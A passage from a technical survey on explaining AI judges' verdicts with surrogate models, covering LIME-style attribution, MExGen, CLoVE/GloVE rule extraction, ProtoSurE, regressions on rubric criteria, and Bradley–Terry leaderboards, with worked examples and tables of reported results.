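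Some pairwise judges return only "A" or "B", but a prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) asks for a short comparison and then a rating from 1 to 9 for each answer. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, and a good explanation could help a user check whether the judge did so.

LIME needs almost no changes for pointwise judging, since the score takes the place of the classifier's probability. But a judge that returns whole numbers may give the same score after most deletions, which leaves the surrogate with little to fit. If the interface shows probabilities, the user can average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that gives a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3 then has a score of 3.7, and a deletion that slightly changes those probabilities also changes the score.

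A language model's score can change very little when sentences are removed. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) had nine open language models rate teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts from 1 to 7. Each model also picked ten sentences as the most influential, and the researchers removed these one by one. Removing all ten lowered the score by an average of only 0.03 to 0.39 points, depending on the model. Increases and decreases partly cancel in these averages, so the effect on individual transcripts may have been larger. Removing random sentences of similar length had almost no effect in the three models tested that way. The researchers computed SHAP attributions only for smaller models trained on the transcripts, so the study doesn't show how well a surrogate fitted to the language models would have done.

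For some judges, we can calculate part of the explanation without a surrogate. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) study judges that answer a checklist of yes/no questions and pass a text only if every answer is yes (*Rubrics Carry the Standard*). They prove that the Shapley value divides a failure equally among the failed checks, so if two checks fail, each gets one half. Calculating this split takes no extra calls to the judge, but the split doesn't explain why the judge answered "no" to those two questions.

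### LIME for a choice between two answers

A pairwise verdict depends on two texts, so the user has to alter both, whereas EXS altered only the higher-ranked document.

The user first splits both answers into sentences and makes copies of the pair with some sentences missing from either answer. The judge then compares each altered pair twice, once with A first and once with B first. Each time, the user reads off the probability p that the judge gives to "A is better" and converts it to log-odds:

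log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds are zero when the judge is undecided, positive when it favours A and negative when it favours B. They suit a linear surrogate because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a surrogate that predicted the probability directly, as a sum of attributions, could easily give a value above 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the log-odds are A's quality score minus B's, so if each score is a sum over sentences, the log-odds are too.

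Finally, the user averages the log-odds from the two orders and fits a linear model with one weight for each sentence.

Suppose someone asks how to hard-boil an egg. Answer A is "Boil it for nine minutes. Then cool it in cold water so that it peels easily. Enjoy!" Answer B is "Boil it for ten minutes. Eggs cook faster at high altitude." The last sentence is false, because water boils at a lower temperature there. If we always keep the first sentence of each answer, we can keep or remove each of the other three, which gives eight versions of the pair. The judge's log-odds in this table are invented.

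| Sentences removed | Log-odds, A shown first | Log-odds, B shown first | Average | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cold water | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Enjoy | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Altitude | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cold water, enjoy | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cold water, altitude | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Enjoy, altitude | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
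| All three | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

With all versions weighted equally, the surrogate has a starting value of −0.6 and attributions of +1.0 for the cold water sentence, −0.1 for "Enjoy!" and +0.9 for the altitude sentence. Its R² is 0.99. The altitude sentence belongs to B, so its positive attribution means it counts against B. A wins partly because of its own advice and partly because of B's mistake. Removing either sentence leaves A slightly ahead, but removing both makes B the winner.

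The judge in this example favours the first answer by 0.8, whichever answer that is, which is enough to change the winner in six of the eight versions. A user who always showed A first would find the same three attributions but would never see A lose. Averaging the two orders cancels the bias here because it is the same for every version. If the judge gave more weight to the content of the first answer, the attributions would differ between the orders, so it is worth also fitting a surrogate to each order separately.

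The closest published tests on choices between two answers involve reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) alters one answer at a time, compares it with the other original answer and records whether the preference flips. It does not fit a surrogate to a single choice. In the egg example, no change to just one answer flips the average verdict, so this method would report only changes that left the winner the same. The surrogate also shows how close each change came to flipping the verdict.

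*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to describe what influences a reward model's preference, then checks whether edits based on the description change the reward in the expected direction. For one reward model, edits based on the trained model's descriptions passed the combined test of adding and removing the described feature less than half the time (48.44%), compared with 35.57% for edits based on GPT-4o's descriptions.

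### Practical obstacles

The egg example needs only 16 calls to the judge, but real answers are longer. Two answers of ten sentences each have 20 sentences to vary. With LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations, each judged in both orders, explaining one verdict would take 10,000 calls. MExGen uses five to ten perturbations per sentence, which would reduce this to between 200 and 400 calls. That is practical for one disputed verdict, but explaining the 1,200 verdicts behind a six-chatbot leaderboard on MT-bench would still take at least 240,000 calls.

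Judges can also return different verdicts on identical input, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the Shapley value assumes a model that always gives the same output for the same input. A surrogate fitted to only one verdict per version could attribute a random change to a missing sentence.

Many interfaces return only text, not the probability, but the user can estimate it by repeating the question and counting the verdicts. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each pair of responses 50 times in random order and used the share of verdicts for each response. Doing the same for the egg example would take 400 calls, and each attribution would have a standard error of about 0.2. The user could be confident about the +1.0 and the +0.9 but not about the −0.1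 for "Enjoy!". If all 50 verdicts favour A, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so the user has to adjust the counts slightly.

Asking the judge for two ratings takes fewer calls, because a single call gives a numerical difference between them. But the ratings are coarse. If the judge rates both versions of a pair 8 and 6, the ratings don't show whether there was a small change in its preference.

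Probabilities can also mislead when the judge writes a comparison before its verdict. The comparison may already determine the final letter, so the probability of "A" may be near 1 even if another run would have favored B. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how stable such a verdict is.

Asking the judge for its reasons would be far simpler, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to texts and found that judges' explanations often rationalised the verdict after the fact. The study covered only summaries and reported no confidence intervals. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines another shortcut, taking the explanation from an open stand-in model whose probabilities are visible.

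### MExGen: explaining text output at a lower cost

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME and SHAP to language models that answer in sentences. Its method, MExGen, deals with two of the obstacles above, the cost of calls and the lack of a number to explain.

A function called a scalarizer turns each output into a number. When the interface shows probabilities, MExGen removes part of the input and measures how likely the model still is to write its original output:

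S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier words of y, x)

Here x is the altered input, y is the original output and ℓ is the length of y in tokens, the words or word pieces that the model generates one at a time. When the interface returns only text, MExGen compares the new output with the original one. In the paper's illustration, a model is given a passage about Beyoncé and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. If the output stays the same after a deletion, it scores 1.0. "She was born in Houston" scores 0.4, and "Not in the context" scores 0.01.

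MExGen saves model calls by starting with whole sentences. It fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but with only five or ten perturbations per sentence, each leaving out only a few sentences. It then splits the sentences with the highest attributions into phrases or words and repeats the fit, leaving the other sentences whole. Suppose a text has 20 sentences of four phrases each, and MExGen splits the top two. The first round has 20 units and the second has 26 (18 sentences and eight phrases), so ten perturbations per unit take 460 calls. Starting with all 80 phrases would take 800.

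Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia passages, with 500 to 1,000 examples for each model and dataset. They deleted the units with the highest attributions until 20% of the tokens were gone, and measured how far the output moved from the original. The table shows the area under the resulting curve. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

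| Task and dataset | Model | MExGen's version of LIME | Deleting one unit at a time | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, XSUM | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Summaries, XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| Summaries, XSUM | Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
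| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Questions, SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Questions, SQuAD | Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen beats Partition SHAP in seven of eight rows. With the same units and number of calls, it also clearly beats ordinary LIME in the one setting where the researchers could run both. But its linear surrogate does only slightly better than deleting one unit at a time, a method that fits no surrogate. Most of the gain over Partition SHAP may therefore come from the choice of units.

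MExGen also did better than asking the model to rank the parts of its own input, although in the two tests on DeepSeek-V3 its lead was small in one (14.1 against 13.5) and larger in the other (12.7 against 10.5). In a study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on text similarity were more faithful than those based on probabilities, and 35% thought the reverse. This result is encouraging for users of text-only interfaces, but the study measured only how faithful people believed the explanations to be.

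The deletion test checks whether the attributions are in the right order. It doesn't measure how closely the surrogate's predictions match the model's outputs, so these results can't be compared with R² or label agreement.

MExGen's text-only scalarizers may not work well on judges. If the judge returns only "A" or "B", comparing the new text with the old one gives just two possible values. If it also writes a comparison, the similarity score may fall when the wording changes but the verdict doesn't. The probability of the verdict, or the share of repeated verdicts, is a better number to explain. MExGen's move from sentences to phrases should carry over more easily. Removing whole sentences also leaves more natural text than removing single words, though less natural than fluent rewriting.

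### CLoVE: from important words to reasons

A list of words such as "cut" and "off" may not tell a user much about why a judge called a request harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines LIME with plain-language explanations in a local method called CLoVE.

Their example is the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a judge wrongly labels harmful. CLoVE builds an explanation as follows:

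1. A language model called the generator argues for each possible label and condenses the arguments into short concepts. Concepts for "harmful" might include "cutting off heads", and those for "harmless" might include "culinary context". The generator is separate from the judge because many judges of this kind can return only a label.
2. LIME finds the words that push the judge towards each label. Here "cut off" counts towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" count towards "harmless".
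3. Another language model, the verifier, discards every concept that LIME's words for the same label don't support.
4. The remaining concepts form a rule. The question is harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

The DESPITE part can help someone improve the judge's instructions, for instance by adding an exception for cooking.

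The procedure Gajcin and colleagues describe for CLoVE doesn't test whether its concepts are sufficient to flip the outcome, although they write that CLoVE verifies this. The verifier compares concepts with the words LIME picks and never runs the judge on a text that lacks the concept. If LIME picks the wrong words, the verifier will accept the wrong concepts. It could also accept a concept that fits the words but had no influence on the verdict. The paper reports no fidelity score for these local explanations.

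It does measure the fidelity of a global summary, which a second method, GloVE, builds from the local explanations. GloVE treats the concepts as points in a network and links those that appear on opposite sides of the same rule. It then groups similar concepts that support the same label and has a language model suggest names for each group. To pick the name that covers the most concepts, it uses a program that estimates whether one statement follows from another. GloVE merges those concepts under the new name, keeps their links and repeats the process. The result is a set of rules of the form "harmful IF this concept is present DESPITE one of these".

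The researchers applied GloVE to two guardrail models, which are judges that label text as harmful or harmless. On seven datasets, they compared GloVE with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to words that local explanations mark as important. The table shows label agreement with each judge.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
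| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GloVE does much better than GELPE on Granite Guardian, but on LlamaGuard it has higher agreement on only one dataset. Several of the highest scores are also weak evidence about the rules, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests. A surrogate that always answered "harmful" would probably match a competent judge on nearly all of them.

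For LlamaGuard, always answering "harmless" would also have matched the judge at least as often as GloVE did on two harder datasets, XSTest and OpenAIMod, if the paper's F1 scores refer to the harmful label. F1 is low when a surrogate misses most of the texts that the judge labels harmful. On XSTest, GELPE's agreement of 0.63 and F1 score of only 0.08 imply that LlamaGuard labelled at least 61% of the texts harmless. A constant "harmless" would have matched it at least that often, compared with 60% for GloVE. On OpenAIMod, the same calculation gives at least 61%, compared with 57% for GloVE.

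Gajcin and colleagues also count robustness to paraphrasing as a strength of GloVE's rules. When they pasted unrelated text around the OpenAIMod examples, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 0.29, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 0.04. That might make the rules a better filter but not a more faithful surrogate, since they no longer seem to match the judge's verdicts.

Eighteen people then used the explanations to predict a judge's label for ten prompts from XSTest. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw GELPE's, which is not a significant difference. The GloVE group rated its explanations as more useful, but the researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand them.

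### ProtoSurE: comparing sentences with examples

*Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) introduced ProtoSurE, which explains a verdict by comparing each sentence with typical sentences called prototypes. ProtoSurE fits one surrogate to a whole dataset, which makes it global, but it also explains each text separately.

A neural network turns each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. ProtoSurE then measures how similar the sentence is to each prototype and multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight for each label. In one hotel review, the sentence "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype whose weight for "positive" is 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the service and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02.

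Wei and colleagues fitted ProtoSurE to four language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, in each case using 2,000 texts labelled by the model. The models classified film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. ProtoSurE gave the same label as the model for 89.58% of texts on average. Agreement ranged from 70.2% for one model on encyclopedia entries to 98.7% for another on hotel reviews. With only 128 training texts, agreement was already 80% to 85% in most cases.

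They also ranked ProtoSurE against four attribution methods on six tests, such as how much the model's confidence falls without the sentences marked as important. ProtoSurE had the best average rank, 1.55, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.46. SHAP came fourth at 3.60. The other methods score individual tokens, and the researchers averaged these scores to get a value for each sentence, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

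Standard ProtoSurE needs the model's internal calculations to find the most important words. Without that information, average agreement fell by less than one percentage point for each model, so a version that uses only inputs and outputs looks feasible. Either way, the surrogate isn't fully readable, because a user can see that a sentence resembles a prototype but not why the neural network treats them as similar.

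A judge that labels one answer at a time is similar to the classifiers in this test, so ProtoSurE might work on it with little change. Pairwise judging would be harder because the surrogate treats a text as an unordered set of sentences and would have to track which answer each sentence came from. It also adds up a separate contribution from each sentence, so it would have trouble with a judge that penalises one answer for omitting something only because the other includes it.

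## Can a few simple criteria together explain a judge's verdicts as a whole?

The most direct test uses judges that score an answer on several named criteria and also give an overall verdict. Researchers treat the criterion scores as simple proxies, combine them in one formula, and measure how closely it reproduces the verdicts. So far, the match has ranged from poor to fairly good, depending on the judge.

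Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this measure schematic adherence. They applied it to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena on which a language model judges the answers. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, give the two formulas. The first is linear:

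o = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfⱼ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict as a number, fⱼ is the score on criterion j, βⱼ is that criterion's fitted weight, and ε is the part the formula misses. The second formula adds squares and products:

o = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfⱼ + Σⱼ βⱼⱼfⱼ² + Σⱼ<ₗ βⱼₗfⱼfₗ + ε

A formula with product terms can represent a judge that rewards good style only when the answer is accurate. For five criteria, the linear formula has six numbers to fit, and the longer formula with product terms has 21. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two formulas' R² values. If both formulas are scored on the verdicts they were fitted to, the higher value is always the longer formula's.

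R² ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, a surrogate with an R² of 0.10 would rank two answers in the same order as the judge about 60% of the time, and one with an R² of 0.74 would do so about 83% of the time. Both judges are small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the range may differ for current judges.

### What a low R² can mean

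Feuer and colleagues treat whatever the stated criteria leave unexplained in a judge's verdicts as implicit bias, meaning influences outside those criteria. They describe √(1 − R²) as a fraction of the variance, but the unexplained fraction is 1 − R². For GPT-4o-mini, that fraction is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, while the square root is 0.51. Some of the 0.26 may have causes other than bias.

One possible cause is that the judge uses different criteria for different questions. Suppose it goes entirely by accuracy on half of the questions and entirely by style on the other half, and the two scores are unrelated and vary equally. The best formula based on the two scores gives each a weight of one half and reaches an R² of only 0.5, even if it can also use their squares and product. Letting the weights depend on the type of question would raise R² to 1, because each verdict depends on only one criterion.

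Another cause is noise. If a fifth of the variance in a judge's overall scores changes at random from run to run, no surrogate can have an R² above 0.8. Noise in the criterion scores lowers R² further. If the overall score would follow a single criterion exactly without noise, but a fifth of the variance in each score is independent noise, R² is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A judge that writes all its scores in one response may make the same random error in several of them, which would raise R² again.

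The amount of noise depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6% of verdicts flipped on a rerun at temperature 1. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes a study by Ayyagari that reran four judges ten times at temperature 0 and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls. For essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores to the temperature the researchers chose.

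Noise on this scale can't explain an R² of 0.10. In the single-criterion example, noise alone would lower R² that far only if it made up about 68% of the variance in both scores. If the scores were normally distributed, about 40% of the judge's verdicts would then flip on a rerun. The measured flip rates come from other judges, so DeepSeek-R1-32B could be noisier. In 2026, Feuer and colleagues ran each of their judges five times to measure this variation. Dividing R² by the share of the verdict's variance that repeats from run to run would give a fairer measure of how much the criteria explain.

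### Criteria that move together

A high R² doesn't show that a judge uses all of its criteria. Suppose the overall score is the average of an accuracy score and a helpfulness score, and the correlation between those two is 0.93. Each score alone then has an R² of 0.965, so anyone who tested only one of them would conclude that it explains nearly all the variation in the overall score.

In 2025, Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between criteria, so the example isn't extreme. If five criteria all had a correlation of 0.93 with one another, a single common factor would account for 94% of their variance. The standard error of each criterion's weight would be about 3.4 times as large as if the criteria were uncorrelated. The formula could still predict the verdict well, but its individual weights would be unreliable.

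Scores for more specific tasks overlap less. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that correlations among five criteria over 210 attempts averaged about 0.60, ranging from 0.45 between data integrity and formatting to 0.74 between data integrity and correct execution. The paper concludes that the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities.

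Some of this overlap is real, because a careful answer is often both accurate and complete. Some may be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. To reduce this effect, a user can ask the judge about one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly uses this method, but also runs its judges on whole rubrics. Separate requests multiply the number of calls by the number of criteria, but the paper found that the cost rises by a much smaller factor. For a fidelity test, the overall verdict should also come from its own request. Otherwise the judge can adjust the verdict to fit the criterion scores it has just written, and R² will overstate how well the criteria explain verdicts given without those scores.

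### Discovering the criteria from the verdicts

The stated criteria may not be the ones that matter, so some researchers search for criteria that predict a judge's choices. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) did this for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge chose between two answers to each of 27,734 prompts from three human preference datasets. They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would have dominated the choice.

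The researchers first computed an embedding of each whole answer and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time, to break these differences down into 32 features. To name each feature, they gave GPT-5.1 the five pairs in which the feature was strongest and had it generate a description, such as refusing a request or giving a concrete answer. GPT-5 mini then labelled which answer in each of 100 other pairs fitted the description better. The researchers kept the description only if these labels matched the feature's values significantly better than chance.

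They compared this method with four others. One used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the differences vary most. The supervised methods extracted features from inside a neural network trained to predict the judge's choices. The scores in the table are ROC-AUC for a logistic regression on the 32 features, so 0.5 is chance.

| Source of the 32 features | Features with a validated description | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
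|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised network, then autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The most readable features predict the verdicts poorly. Under a simple model with normally distributed predictions, an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 means matching about 58% to 61% of the judge's choices, and 0.81 to 0.84 means matching about 73% to 76%. The scores use all 32 features, including those without a validated description, so a surrogate limited to the 18 that people can read would probably do slightly worse.

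Wedgwood and colleagues infer from the supervised methods' lead that the judges' choices depend on the embeddings in a nonlinear way. But the supervised network also received the prompt, while the other methods received only the difference between the answers. Some of the lead may therefore come from having the prompt. For example, a judge might prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous and a full answer when it isn't, and a feature that records only "refuses" would not capture this. Adding the type of request to the readable features would test this explanation.

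The discovered features are useful for comparing judges with people, even though they don't reproduce the verdicts well. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length and the other features constant. All three judges favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced uncertainty, while people preferred the opposite. The effect of fulfilling a harmful request on an answer's win rate was about six percentage points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 was more cautious than Reddit's users about self-help measures such as lawsuits and surveillance.

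A second approach takes the criteria from the judge's own reasons. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask a language model how two items differ and which is stronger on each point. A second call groups differently worded reasons into shared features. A statistical model then estimates a score for every item on every feature from two probabilities:

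P(the judge mentions the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(the first item wins on it, if mentioned) = σ(Δ + β)

Here Δ is the first item's score on the feature minus the second's, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. γ measures how readily the judge mentions this feature, and β measures the judge's preference for whichever item comes first. The function log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the absolute value of Δ.

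Suppose γ is −1 and β is 0.2. If two cover letters are equally strong on work experience, the judge mentions experience 42% of the time and names the first letter as stronger in 55% of those cases. If the first letter's score is higher by 1, these numbers rise to 53% and 77%. If the difference is 3, the judge mentions experience 88% of the time. So when the judge doesn't mention a feature, that is evidence that the two items are similar on it. The model uses this evidence, but a simple count of the reasons would discard it.

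Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters with known differences, such as years of experience or knowledge of Python. It recovered all the planted features it was meant to find, while a language model asked to read all the letters at once missed some and merged others. On real online debates, the features predicted which arguments persuaded people about as accurately as established methods did. The researchers also use the features to break down a language model's overall preferences. But the cover letter and debate tests measure how well the method recovers planted features and predicts human opinions, not how faithfully it explains a judge's verdicts.

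The judge's reasons may also be rationalisations, as *Faithful or Fabricated?* found, but the extracted features could still make a good surrogate. Testing this would require fitting the overall verdicts to the feature scores on some pairs and measuring pair agreement on new pairs.

### Length as a single proxy

Answer length is the simplest proxy for a judge, and any set of criteria should predict the judge's verdicts better than length alone. On academic questions from Reddit, Wedgwood and colleagues found that many of the discovered features mainly reflected how wordy and formal an answer was. GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal answers, while people preferred shorter, more casual ones.

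AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard, added a length correction in 2024. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with the difference in length as one input, then sets that difference to zero to estimate how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The correction doesn't measure how many verdicts length alone would reproduce. A surrogate that always picks the longer answer would measure that without extra calls to the judge.

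Criteria with other names can also partly measure length. If longer answers are usually more complete, a regression can't easily separate length from completeness, for the same reason that it couldn't separate accuracy from helpfulness in the earlier example. If a surrogate using only length were nearly as faithful as one using five named criteria, that would suggest the criteria add little beyond length, whatever their weights.

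### Sixty-one features of an essay

The highest fidelity in this group of studies comes from a model that scores school essays. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained versions of DeBERTa, a text model much smaller than modern chatbots, on human scores for three writing tasks with about 12,700 essays each. For each task, one model scored expression and another scored conventions (grammar and mechanics), making six black-box models.

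The researchers described each essay by 61 features, including sentence length, vocabulary, punctuation problems and the word overlap between neighbouring sentences. They tried four ways of predicting the DeBERTa scores from these features. Three reduced the features to a few summary scores and fitted a linear formula to those. The fourth was a random forest of 100 decision trees. The last column converts R² to pair agreement, again assuming a joint normal distribution.

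| Surrogate | R² across the six models | Approximate pair agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Six groups of features chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 | 69–77% |
| Three to ten clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | 67–77% |
| Up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | 73–88% |
| Random forest on all 61 features | 0.81–0.95 | 86–93% |

The random forest had the highest R² for all six models. It was scored on essays held out from fitting, while the other three surrogates were scored on the essays they were fitted to, so Hemenway and Wolfe caution against a strict comparison. The difference in scoring hardly matters for the theory-based surrogate, because overfitting seven numbers to about 12,700 essays would raise R² by less than 0.001.

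A more serious problem is that the summaries may have been poor. The clustering step groups features that are strongly correlated in either direction, and the next step averages the features in each group. Flesch Reading Ease, for example, is higher for easier texts, while the Flesch–Kincaid grade level is higher for harder ones. Averaging the two cancels out most of the information unless the software reverses one of them first. If their correlation is −0.9, the average keeps only 5% of the variance of either one. The low scores for the clusters may therefore underestimate how much a few well-built criteria could explain.

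The random forest is also far from simple. Each tree can have up to ten splits in a row and so up to 1,024 end points, or 102,400 across the whole forest. Nobody can read that many, so the researchers used SHAP to explain the forest, which means the user sees an explanation of a surrogate. The study didn't include a linear model on all 61 features, which would have needed only 62 numbers. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that, without this comparison, they can't show whether the forest did better because it can represent interactions or just because it kept all the features separate.

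The most important feature for all six models was "cohesion strength", which combines the word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness", which rises with the number of sentences up to five, also ranked high in all six. So length, or something close to it, probably accounts for part of the fidelity here too. The expression and conventions models shared 15 to 18 of their top 20 features and differed mainly in the weight of each feature.

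These results don't carry over directly to language models used as judges. A trained essay scorer rates one kind of text and always gives the same essay the same score, while a benchmark judge compares answers to very different questions and its verdicts vary between runs. The study does show that readable features can closely reproduce a neural scorer's ratings on a narrow task, as long as a flexible model combines them.

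### Leaderboards and the Bradley–Terry model

A leaderboard reduces thousands of verdicts to one score per chatbot. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a strength sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Software picks the chatbot strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. If chatbot A is one unit stronger than B and B is one unit stronger than C, the model predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. The third number follows from the first two, so a judge that matched the first two but preferred A to C only 60% of the time would not fit the model, even though its preferences contain no cycle.

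The strengths are themselves a very compact surrogate for the judge. A researcher could turn them into an explanation by replacing each strength with a weighted sum of criteria, such as average accuracy and average length. The individual verdicts are a harder test of that explanation than the order of six chatbots, which is a poor test because, by Cover's count, a weighted sum of five criteria can usually produce all 720 possible orders.

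A judge's verdicts may also contain cycles, which no single score can reproduce. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, measured how often such cycles occur in the choices of eight open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The judges compared every pair of 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles, and every pair of six replies for each of 60 conversations. The cycle rate is the share of trios that form a cycle:

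cycle rate = (number of trios that form a cycle) / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6)

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would have an average cycle rate of 0.25. When the judges compared replies by how engaging they were, the average cycle rate was 0.44. This can't be a rate of true cycles, because with one verdict per pair, six items allow at most eight cycles among their 20 trios, a rate of 0.40.

This is probably because the judges gave different answers when the two replies swapped places. If the calculation uses both verdicts for each pair, a trio can count as a cycle in both directions, and a preference for the first reply raises the rate. A judge that picked the first reply 60% of the time, regardless of content, would have an expected rate of 2 × 0.6³ = 0.43. The reported rate therefore shows that the judges were inconsistent, but it doesn't measure how many cycles would remain after averaging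 the two orders. Qian and colleagues also cite earlier work on such cycles, including TrustJudge (2025), which proposed combining probabilities to reduce them.

The true cycle rate sets a lower limit on the share of verdicts that a single score gets wrong. The score misses at least one pair in every cycle, and with n items each pair belongs to n − 2 trios, so the share of pairs it misses is at least a third of the cycle rate. For 16 summaries and a cycle rate of 0.10, there would be 56 cycles, and a single score would get at least four of the 120 pairs wrong. The actual share can be higher than the limit. In the Paley tournament on seven items, the cycle rate is 0.40, which gives a lower limit of 13%, but the best order misses a third of the pairs.

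Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't remove this drawback. Qian and colleagues found that for most judges, Bradley–Terry rankings of the summaries matched human rankings better than rankings by average win probability did. The improvement probably comes from averaging each pair's probabilities over the two presentation orders, which they did before fitting the model but apparently not before computing the average win probabilities. They credit the model's single consistent ranking, but when every pair has been compared, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to probabilities ranks items in the same order as their average win probability.

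Noise affects leaderboards less than single verdicts because some changes cancel out. On a 100-question benchmark, the 13.6% flip rate in *The Coin Flip Judge?* means about 14 verdicts change on a rerun. If these changes are equally likely to help either chatbot, the number of wins typically shifts by about four. According to the paper, this noise could still reverse the order of two neighbouring chatbots whose scores are up to ten points apart. In Ayyagari's reruns at temperature 0, the main judge's overall ranking stayed the same.

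The same cancelling makes it easy for a surrogate to reproduce a leaderboard. Suppose a judge prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y on 300 of 500 questions, and a surrogate matches each verdict with 60% probability. On average, the surrogate gives X 260 wins, and if its errors are independent, it ranks X first about four times in five. With 80% agreement, it almost always ranks X first. But if the surrogate relies on length and Y writes longer answers, its errors all favour Y, and adding more questions won't correct the order.

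## Does a surrogate that matches the outputs show why the model decided?

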